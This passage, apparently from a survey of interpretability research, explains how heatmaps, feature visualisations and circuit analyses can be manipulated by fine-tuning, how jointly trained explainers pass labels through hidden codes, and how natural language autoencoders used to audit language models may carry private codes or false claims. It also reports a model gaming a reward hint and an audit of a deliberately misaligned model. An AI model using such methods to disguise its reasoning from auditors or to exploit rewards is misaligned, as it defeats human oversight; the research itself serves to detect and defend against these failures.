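The projection also takes a lot of computation, because it requires estimating the directions of the data around each input. For simple images of digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image's nearest neighbours. For small colour photographs the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained a second network to learn the surface the data lie on, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They call larger collections such as ImageNet a challenge for future work.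 The projected maps they could compute were much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who trained against them directly.

### Smoothing and adversarial training

The curvature bound suggests a less demanding remedy for altered images. Dombrowski and colleagues left the network's predictions alone but computed its explanation with softplus in place of ReLU, with β around 1. This recovered the original explanation map. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image and had a similar effect but took more computation. Both were still substantially more robust than the plain methods when the attacker knew about the smoothing. However, the map now describes a smoothed version of the network that made the decision.

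Smoothing does not change the explanation in the two-feature example. The model there is a plane, so its gradient is (1 − λ, λ) at every point, and averaging over noisy copies of the input gives the same gradient. Smoothing removes sharp bends, but a developer who fine-tunes a model can change the slope of the whole function away from the data. In real networks, smoothing does make manipulation harder. Heo and colleagues had to sacrifice around 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy before SmoothGrad's maps looked convincingly wrong.

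Another defence, *adversarial training*, changes the network itself. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether this also protects Grad-CAM, using a small network and small photographs in ten classes. Three ordinary versions, which consider only predictions, cut the success rate to 0% for attacks that make the heatmap show a chosen square without changing the prediction. The researchers had expected to need special versions that train on attacks against the explanation. One of these did about as well as the ordinary versions, but with two others the attack still succeeded on 99.9% and 69.2% of images. The researchers don't know why the ordinary versions work so well.

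Accuracy on unaltered images fell from at least 91.57% to between 75% and 80%, a loss many developers would not accept for a more stable heatmap. The defence also covers only altered images. Heo and colleagues had already fine-tuned an adversarially trained ResNet50 so that its heatmaps highlighted the border of the image. They continued the adversarial training throughout, and the model's accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images held up.

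### Feature visualisations and circuits

Some methods describe a network's parts instead of a single decision. A *feature visualisation* shows what one unit responds to. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the unit's activation, until something like a feather or a dog's face appears. It follows gradients through images that don't look like photographs, and training has not determined how the network behaves on such images.

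Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave the Inception-V1 network a small detector that tells photographs from synthetic images and switches each unit in the last layer between two behaviours. A unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An inspector could spot the added parts, but Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, manipulated visualisations without adding any. They fine-tuned the network so that the gradient leads from the usual starting noise straight to an image of their choice, and added a second loss term to hold the network's activations on real images steady.

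Their main demonstration was a weapon detector they had deliberately trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, the visualisation of the relevant feature showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. A simple check exposed the manipulation, because none of the 100 real test images that most strongly activated the feature showed a penguin.

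In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) then used the ProxPulse attack to change the synthetic images and the top real images together, which reduced accuracy by less than one point. So looking at real images is not a complete defence either.

Nanfack and colleagues also examined *circuits*, small sub-networks that reproduce the behaviour of one unit. Circuits were more robust to ProxPulse. At least half the channels in each earlier layer of an example circuit remained after the attack, and pruning the circuit further restored the original visualisation. The researchers then wrote a second attack, CircuitBreaker, aimed at the scores that decide which connections belong to a circuit. Those scores multiply each weight by a gradient, so fine-tuning can change them, as it can change a heatmap. In the image network AlexNet, the new rankings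 correlated only weakly with the old ones, except in the target unit's own layer, while accuracy stayed about the same. The attack worked less well on several circuits at once. The researchers left defences to later work, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) has since proposed stability guarantees for circuits.

Networks that nobody has tampered with show some of the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary Inception-V1 processes photographs of a class and the visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, it processed the two about as differently as it processes photographs of unrelated things. They also proved that one can't tell from where a function reaches its maximum and minimum whether its value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless one already knows a great deal about the function. They still recommend visualisations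 for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

### Whether the new explanation is false

Suppose a developer changes λ from 0 to 1. The model then uses x₂ instead of x₁, and the map changes to match. This is manipulation, because a person arranged the change and the model's behaviour on the data is the same, but the new map is perfectly faithful. The bank's disguised classifier, by contrast, still penalises women exactly as much as before, but its map leads readers to think otherwise.

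Nobody can read λ off a large network, so telling these cases apart takes an experiment. Heo and colleagues ran one on DenseNet121 after lowering the scores of its top pixels. They altered parts of each image in the order of importance given by a heatmap and measured how quickly the network's performance declined. When they followed the *original* heatmap, the original and manipulated networks declined almost identically. When they followed the new heatmap, the manipulated network declined more slowly than when they chose parts at random. The network was evidently still using the old pixels, so the new map was false. This is good evidence for that network and that penalty, though the test relies on altered images that are off-distribution.

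The evidence on units and circuits is more mixed. Bareeva and colleagues note that ProxPulse preserves accuracy but doesn't explicitly preserve the network's internal activations, so it may change the mechanism as well as the explanation. Nanfack and colleagues' own figures support this for one layer of AlexNet. They ranked images by how strongly they activated each channel, before and after the attack. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.75 in the fifth layer, so the channels there still responded to much the same images. The correlation was −0.28 in the fourth layer, where the new visualisations may describe what the channels now respond to.

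CircuitBreaker is even harder to classify, because the circuits found after the attack reproduced their unit's activations about as well as the original circuits had. The new circuits may accurately describe a changed network, or the network may have contained several good circuits from the start, as Méloux and colleagues' tiny network did.

The robot's engineers could check their own heatmap more easily. If fine-tuning shifts its highlight from the sign to the crowd, they can test the robot at a full corridor with the sign switched off. If the robot still takes the ramp with a light parcel, the network now responds to people, and trying to improve the heatmap has made the robot safer. If it doesn't, the heatmap misrepresents what the network responds to.

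## Explainers that pass the answer in code to the model they are trained with

The researchers who fine-tuned networks to produce false heatmaps chose those heatmaps in advance. Misleading explanations can also arise without anyone intending them. The best-documented cases involve explainers that are trained with the model that uses their output.

### Select first, then predict

The usual design is the one from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, with a *selector* that picks out a few words or pixels and a *predictor* that labels the input from those alone. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

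E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s) ].

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. The selector turns x into a string s of ones and zeros, and m(x, s) is the input with every unselected feature blanked out. The predictor assigns probability q to the correct label, and R(s) grows with the number of selected features. The selector and predictor therefore do best together when they are accurate with as few features as possible.

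In this design, the predictor receives only the selected words, so the unselected ones can't affect what it does with them. LIME and gradient maps don't offer this guarantee. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call the guarantee "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. But the selector has read the whole text, and the objective rewards any selection from which this particular predictor can recover the label.

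### The first word or the last

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave a simple example of how this goes wrong. Suppose the full text of a review always shows whether it is positive or negative. The selector classifies the review, then passes on only the first word if it is negative and only the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from the word's position. Each explanation is one word long, but a reader who sees "the" highlighted in one review and "again" in another learns nothing about either review.

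Yu and colleagues call this *degeneration*. They argue that it can happen to any pair trained only to cooperate, provided the selector is powerful enough to predict the label on its own.

They also looked for such a code in practice, using reviews of the appearance of beers and a strict limit on how much text the selector could pass on. The selector tended to pass on colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of the reviews open with the beer's colour, so the selector nearly always has a colour word to pass on, and it could learn to choose some colours for good reviews and others for bad ones. The pair was right on 76.4% of reviews held back from training, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, which suggests a code that worked mainly on the training reviews. This evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may really prefer some colours, and then a colour word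 would be a weak but real clue to the rating.

### Reading a digit from one pixel

The experiment in *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives much stronger evidence that the selector passes the answer in code. The researchers used L2X, a method that trains the selector and predictor together, on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They let the selector choose only one pixel per image. The predictor then named the digit correctly in 96.0% of test images, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels.

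The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit, so the selector was classifying the digit itself and passing on its answer through the position of the pixel it chose. Choosing one of 784 pixels can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. There are enough pixels to reserve 78 for each digit.

To confirm this, the researchers gave the same pixels to a model that had never trained with the selector. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

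They also proved that such codes are optimal under fairly mild conditions. The input must determine the label with certainty, there must be at least as many features as classes, the penalty must rise with every extra feature, and the predictor must be able to distinguish a blank from a real value. An optimal explainer-predictor pair then selects at most one feature per input. The position of one selected feature is enough to identify the class, so a second feature would add to the penalty without improving accuracy.

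The selector can also use a code when the label is uncertain. It then has to transmit probabilities, and each possible selection can stand for a different set of probabilities. An image of 784 pixels has 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 possible selections of at most two pixels, enough to transmit the probability of a disease to five decimal places.

### Features that only decide which rule applies

A selection can also mislead by omission, even when every feature in it is relevant. For example, a hospital may want to predict deaths among patients with chest pain. Patients first have a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can give the predictor the heart images for some patients and the X-ray for others, without ever including the troponin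 result. The predictor doesn't need that result, because the kind of image it receives already shows whether troponin was abnormal.

A second theorem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* covers this case. It assumes that a decision tree generates the labels, that each branch ends in a rule with its own distinct set of features, and, again, that the penalty rises with the number of features. Under these assumptions, a selector scores better on the objective if it leaves out every feature used only to choose between branches. The proof compares a selector that passes on every feature along the path with one that passes on only the features in the final rule. Both allow perfect use of the data, but the second has a smaller penalty.

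The delivery robot takes the ramp when there is a crowd and the parcel is light, so the weight matters only when there is a crowd. Suppose it makes 1,000 trips, 400 of them through a crowd and 280 of those with a light parcel. An informative selector would show the corridor on every trip and add the scale reading when there is a crowd, for a total of 1,400 features. A second selector could show only the scale reading, and only when there is a crowd, which takes 400 features, because the route network can infer the crowd from the presence of a reading. A third could show a patch of ceiling when the answer is "ramp" and nothing otherwise, which takes 280. All three selectors get every route right, so the objective, which favors fewer features, ranks the third selector first and the informative one last. An engineer who wants to understand the robot would rank them in the opposite order.

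In practice, training does not always reach this optimum. The researchers generated data with eleven features, the last of which determined which of two formulas produced the label. Three jointly trained methods selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and the dataset, whereas the optimum in the theorem is zero. The researchers attribute the gap partly to incomplete optimisation and partly to L2X's limit on the number of selected features, which can be loose enough for L2X to include the eleventh.

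### How a code gets started

These theorems show that codes win once they exist. Liu and colleagues suggest how training could arrive at one. Take a pattern T, such as a full stop, that is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that P(y | T) = P(y). The predictor never meets T in the reviews as a whole. It meets T only when the selector g has picked it, and there the balance can be different:

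P(y | T, g) ≠ P(y).

Suppose that early in training the selector happens to pick a full stop in 30% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. When the predictor receives a full stop, the review is then positive 60% of the time, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as evidence of a positive review. Picking full stops more often in positive reviews now improves the predictions, so the selector learns to do that, which strengthens the predictor's association further, and so on. The two networks created this correlation, which was absent from the data.

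Liu and colleagues show a beer review, which they say they cherry-picked, where an ordinary selector gave the predictor a single full stop and the predictor correctly answered "positive". Their main experiment is less convincing than it first looks. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each text with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random, and then trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contain little real evidence and that the high figure comes from meaningless patterns.

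But the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much information they contain. The other predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests memorisation. Because this selector was not rewarded for accuracy, the experiment shows how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns, but not that a selector will help strengthen them.

Liu and colleagues' other test bears more directly on cooperation. Alongside an ordinary explainer and predictor, they trained an attacker that picks words from a positive review to make the predictor answer "negative", and from a negative review to make it answer "positive". For example, if the predictor treats full stops as a code for "positive", the attacker only has to pick one from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often, though mixed reviews could explain some of this, since a negative review may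 contain praise. They then trained the predictor to answer fifty-fifty on whatever the attacker picked, and the attacker's success rate fell to about half, roughly what guessing would give.

This remedy also brought the selections closer to the words that people had marked as relevant. On hotel reviews about service, an overlap score rose from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. A developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (2025) describes the same failure as an equilibrium in which predictions are correct but explanations have collapsed, and which persists because the selector stops trying new strategies.

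In all these experiments, developers trained for accuracy and brevity, and gradient descent produced the codes without anyone designing them or wanting a misleading explanation. Co-trained selectors are therefore the clearest evidence that ordinary optimisation can find unfaithful explanations. They are also an extreme case, because the explanation is the predictor's only source of information about the input, so every improvement in accuracy depends on what the explanation conveys.

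### Predicting from what was left out

When the selector passes on only a first or last word, nearly all the evidence stays behind. Yu and colleagues used this to detect and discourage codes. They added a third network, the *complement predictor*, which receives only the words the selector left out and tries to predict the label from them. Training then works as follows:

1. The predictor learns to predict the label from the selected words. Call its error L.
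2. The complement predictor learns to predict the label from the remaining words. Call its error L′.
3. The selector learns to keep L low and to make L′ larger than L by at least a margin h. It pays a penalty of max(0, L − L′ + h), on top of the penalties for long or scattered selections.

A selector that passes on a code and leaves the evidence behind now pays for it, because the complement predictor does well.

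The complement predictor made the most difference when the researchers made cheating easy. In one version, a separate classifier reads the whole review first and passes its answer to the selector as an additional input. On the beer reviews, the predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight selected words. A model trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the words were selected at random, so the selector had removed less of the evidence than random selection would have. Adding the complement predictor lowered the predictor's accuracy to 85.3% and accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6%. For an ordinary selector, which doesn't receive the classifier's answer, it lowered accuracy on the leftover words only from 74.6% to 73.2%.

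Yu and colleagues also proved that a selection is optimal under the new objective if it is short, it predicts the label as well as the full text does, and the unselected text leaves enough uncertainty about the label. But a code can meet all three conditions. The three-coin explainer from Puli and colleagues hides the coin that determines which coin the label copies. The complement predictor can't detect this, because the hidden coins predict the label no better than chance. Adding this third network therefore guards against selections that omit evidence for the label, but an explainer can still hide why it chose the evidence it shows.

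### Training the predictor on random selections

Another remedy, the REAL-X method introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, stops the predictor from learning the code. For every training example, the computer tosses a fair coin for each feature and blanks out the features that come up tails. The predictor trains only on these random selections instead of the selector's choices. Since the pattern of blanks is unrelated to the label, the predictor has to rely on the values it receives, and it can't learn to treat the selection of a pixel in the top left corner as a code for a particular label. The selector then learns to pick features that help this predictor, with the usual penalty for picking too many.

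The test, EVAL-X, uses the same idea. A separate model trains on random selections and then predicts labels from the selections being tested. The 11.4% for L2X came from this test. On data with only eleven features, the researchers could compare EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for each possible subset of features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores but ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

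They compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods on the digits. One of these, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation and penalty as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the selector's choices. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether each selection contained enough to diagnose an enlarged heart.

| | Digits: accuracy with its own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | X-rays: average rank from radiologists (1 is best) |
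|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

The comparison with BASE-X is the most informative because it isolates joint training as the cause. On the X-rays, the three joint methods reached at least 73% with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance.

REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor that learned in the same way as the EVAL-X model, so it would be expected to score well in the EVAL-X column. The radiologists' ranking is therefore a useful second check, though it measures whether the selections made sense to doctors, not whether they described the network. REAL-X also included more irrelevant features. On one artificial dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X. On all three artificial datasets, REAL-X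 always selected the feature that decides which formula applies.

Treviso and Martins (2020) took simpler precautions in *The Explanation Game*. They trained an explainer to pass words from a text to a simple second model, the "layperson", which had to guess what a classifier had predicted. To prevent what they call a trivial protocol, they banned common function words from the messages. They also hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time, and by the end of training it had access to the prediction in only 20% of cases. These measures make a code harder to set up but don't rule it out, since the explainer can still work out the prediction from the full text.

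### Codes the predictor can't read

REAL-X doesn't rule out encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. They measure how much the explainer's choice of features reveals about the label beyond the displayed values as

φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ],

where E_v again marks whether the explainer selected exactly the features v, x_v = a are their values, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The quantity φ is zero exactly when there is no encoding. The STRIPE-X score is the EVAL-X score minus a large multiple of φ.

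This definition doesn't require the predictor to understand the code. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, with colours on the left and two pictures of a cat or dog on the right. If the colour is blue, the label describes the upper animal, and if it is red, the lower one. They allowed REAL-X to show one patch per image. In every image in the dataset, it used the colour to select the animal the label described, then showed that animal and hid the colour.

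The arithmetic favours this choice. Suppose colours and animals are equally common and independent. For a predictor that isn't shown the colour, a dog in one picture makes the label "dog" 75% likely, because that picture counts half the time and the other one matches it by chance in half of the remaining cases. A colour without an animal leaves the label at 50%. REAL-X therefore gains by using the colour to find the right picture, although its predictor has no information about why that picture was shown. EVAL-X scored this kind of selection above one that always shows the same picture, and only STRIPE-X ranked them the other way round.

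The one-patch limit matters because an explainer that may show both the colour and the animal does not need to hide anything. Developers who insist on very short explanations may therefore be creating part of the problem.

This kind of omission can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it to judge the film and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. No second model was learning from these lists, so the joint training that produced L2X's code can't explain the omissions.

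### When the explainer already has the answer

LIME and SHAP are not trained with the model they explain, so the two cannot develop a shared code, but their explanations can also reveal more about a label than the input supports. Both methods explain one class at a time, for example why a model might predict that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied what happens when people use the true outcome to choose which class to explain.

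In one example, a discharge note contains the words "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient's chance of readmission is 55%. An explainer asked for evidence of readmission gives "denies" a low score because the word is evidence against readmission. A summary made of the highest-scoring words then mentions chest pain but omits the denial, which makes the chance appear to be 80%.

They called this *label leakage* and proved that it can make a few selected features predict the true outcome better than all the features together. Explainers that have no access to the outcome can't do this on average. In tests on heart traces, retinal images and discharge notes, many of the seven class-by-class methods selected features that predicted better than the full input. Estimation error explains some of this advantage but seemingly not most of it, because methods that can't leak beat the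 full input by much less.

Using the model's predicted class removes the leak on average, though an explanation can still make that class look too likely for a particular patient. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath therefore propose scoring features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes at once. Methods of this kind did better on average for the heart traces and retinal images, and worse for the notes. Leakage resembles one-sided advocacy more than a code, because the words shown mean what they appear to mean and the harm comes from leaving others out.

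### Faithful to the predictor, misleading about the pair

L2X's pixel shows that an explanation can be faithful by one standard and still mislead. In work on text, researchers commonly count a selection as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input, as this pixel was. But anyone who sees it highlighted will assume that its brightness mattered, when only its position did.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, conclude that faithfulness in this sense is not enough. An explanation describes a chain of causes, and people also read a purpose into the chain, such as "it summarised the text and then judged the summary". Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *aligned* if the model behaves as people would expect from that reading. They call it a *Trojan explanation* if information travels in a way readers would not expect.

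A simpler diagnosis, which needs no theory of how people read highlights, is that the explanation is faithful to the predictor but not to the selector and predictor together, which jointly classified the digit. The selector examined the whole image and did the difficult part of the classification, and the pixel doesn't show how. If faithfulness means correctly reporting which features the system relies on, the pixel is not a faithful explanation, because the system relied on the shape of the digit. Giving the engineer a codebook ("this pixel means seven") would remove the misunderstanding that concerns Jacovi and Goldberg, but the engineer still wouldn't know why the image was a seven.

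Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether selections in ordinary text models carry hidden information. They trained a new classifier to predict each model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for a jointly trained model, where chance would give 50%, and 54.2% of the time for FRESH, a method that trains its selector and predictor separately. On product reviews, the gap was smaller, with 60.8% for the jointly trained model and 58.4% for FRESH, so positions can carry some information even when the selector and predictor aren't trained together. The pattern of positions reveals the length of the text, for example, and reviewers may tend to put their verdict at the end. The experiment shows that a code was available, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the predictors used it.

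The possibility of a code makes these explanations less useful, even when no code is in use. Someone disputing a decision can't conclude that the system ignored an unselected word, because the selector may have based its selection entirely on that word. A developer can't tell whether the system relied on the wrong words or misjudged the right ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first decides from the full text, the selector then picks words as evidence for that decision, and the predictor checks that it reaches the same answer from those words alone. Selecting words doesn't reduce accuracy, because the decision has already been made, and readers have less reason to mistake the highlighted words for everything the model considered. But because the predictor has read the whole text, this design can't guarantee that only the selected words affected the decision,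 which was the attraction of the original design.

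## Explainers that put a network's internal states into words

Two networks that train together can come to use a paragraph of fluent English as a code, just as they can use a full stop. This matters for a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has used to inspect its models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input.

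An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input and one that restores it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a short text that people can read.

### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The *target model* is the one the researchers want to understand, and they usually record its activations about two thirds of the way through its layers. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five snippets that describe it. The *reconstructor* reads only those snippets and outputs a vector. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce

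loss = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ],

where h is the original activation, z is the text, R(z) is the reconstructor's vector, and E is an average over many activations and texts.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since every text comes with a correct vector. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. Its reward is higher when the reconstructor turns its description into a vector closer to the original.

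Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what the constant guess would give.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then train both networks on these descriptions. This warm start typically brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

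Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even to be English. The loss compares two vectors, and the text affects it only through what the reconstructor makes of it. Suppose a language model planned the delivery robot's trips, and the verbaliser swapped "crowded" and "empty" in every explanation while the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, and every engineer would read the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can detect such a swap. If V is the verbaliser and σ is any reversible rewriting of texts, then

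(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The proof shows that such pairs are possible, but not that training produces them. In practice, the warm start and a penalty for straying from it keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained rose.

### Evidence that the explanations are useful

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing the explanation should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanations already mentioned a rabbit, which the model later used as its rhyme. The researchers replaced mentions of the rabbit, habit and carrot in the explanation with a mouse, house and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the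 difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

This edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem because its edit contained no numbers for the model to copy. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

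The explanations have also led to discoveries that people could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data. It succeeded less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools.

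The verbaliser in that result began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the motive, and it might have reported that instead of reading the activation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ruled this out in a simpler case. They took four language models and made three fine-tuned copies of each, with each copy hinting at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalisers came from the original models and had never encountered the secret, but they still named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. On prompts that contained none of the words, they named the correct one at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. The text was the same for each copy, so the difference must have come from the activations.

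In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most such models by putting the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations into words. So verbalisers do extract real information, and some of it survives changes to the target model.

### How many of the claims are true

Much of what verbalisers write is nevertheless false. For the Opus 4.6 system, a language model acting as judge found that the input text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Training hardly changed the overall rate of false claims. The false claims are usually related to the subject of the text. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean historical records names a chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

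Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims were true. They advise people to read explanations for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method. A reader can check a claim about the input against the transcript, but has no similar record for checking a claim about the model's reasoning.

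Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how far the reconstruction depends on specific claims. The audit first rescales the match between the original activation and the reconstruction, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Call this score r. A language model then changes a single claim c to a false alternative, for example "Tuesday" to "Friday", and the audit measures the drop,

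Δ(c) = r(original text) − r(text with c changed).

If the drop exceeds a small threshold, the claim is *grounded*, which here means only that the reconstruction relies on it. Explanations from a released verbaliser of the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only 4.2%, 2.1% or 1.6% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded, depending on the threshold.

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the score responds weakly to single details. A related test detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activation. Edits have to be small, because edits that rewrote the surrounding text made the grounded share look about seven times as large.

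The high score came mostly from the explanation's general meaning. Paraphrasing the explanation lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Simple probes trained to read facts from the activation were about a third as accurate on specific details as on the general subject. During its warm start, the verbaliser had learned to write detailed descriptions, and it kept producing details whether or not the activation contained them.

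An experiment from August 2026 tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers asked Claude for deliberately false descriptions of each text and used them to warm-start a verbaliser and a reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï notes that after the joint training, this pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair with an ordinary warm start. But 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning they didn't fit the input text. The ordinary pair did better, though 92.4% of its claims were still implausible, up from 79% before the joint training.

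Training removed text that didn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. It took up space and, because it never changed, gave the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, whereas a false claim can stay if it varies with the activation.

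It is unclear how the pair that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations so well. Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have supplied most of the useful information. Or the false claims may have acted as a code, varying with the input in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know exactly what the activation contains and which words the reconstructor relies on.

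### False words that the reconstructor relies on

Dingeto arranged this by training small language models on stories made from templates, each with a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation after the model had processed the object but before it processed the activity and ending. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The explanation of that activation scored 0.94, although most of it was wrong.

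| Claim in the explanation | Correct word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place: market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object: mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity: paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending: shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false claims affected the reconstruction, but the only true one barely did. "Paint" had the largest effect, although it describes an event that the model hadn't read about, so it can't be describing something in the activation. The verbaliser and reconstructor had learned to use "paint" as a signal for something else.

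Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of the standard method, across two sets of stories. For the items that carried codes, the share of claims the reconstruction relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto's other audit works like the test that exposed the one-pixel code for digits. It replaces the reconstructor with an independent evaluator, a second reconstructor that has never seen the audited pair's explanations and so can't have learned any private meanings. For the items with codes, the grounded share fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the new evaluator wasn't simply worse at reading explanations. The result also held when the evaluator's training texts had different sentence patterns from the audited explanations and shared only their key words.

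The swap can find codes that other checks miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes in word order or phrasing. But these checks could miss a code in which "market" stands for a forest, because a paraphrase with "bazaar" may work just as well.

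Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between released systems for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B to test whether each verbaliser's own reconstructor was better than the other system's at helping to pick a true account of a conversation from among false ones. Qwen's own reconstructor had no advantage. Gemma's gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, but did worse than Qwen's when the account was reworded, and Denamganaï could not explain the reversal. Private codes developed reliably in Dingeto's small synthetic setting, but the evidence for them in released systems is weak for Qwen and mixed for Gemma.

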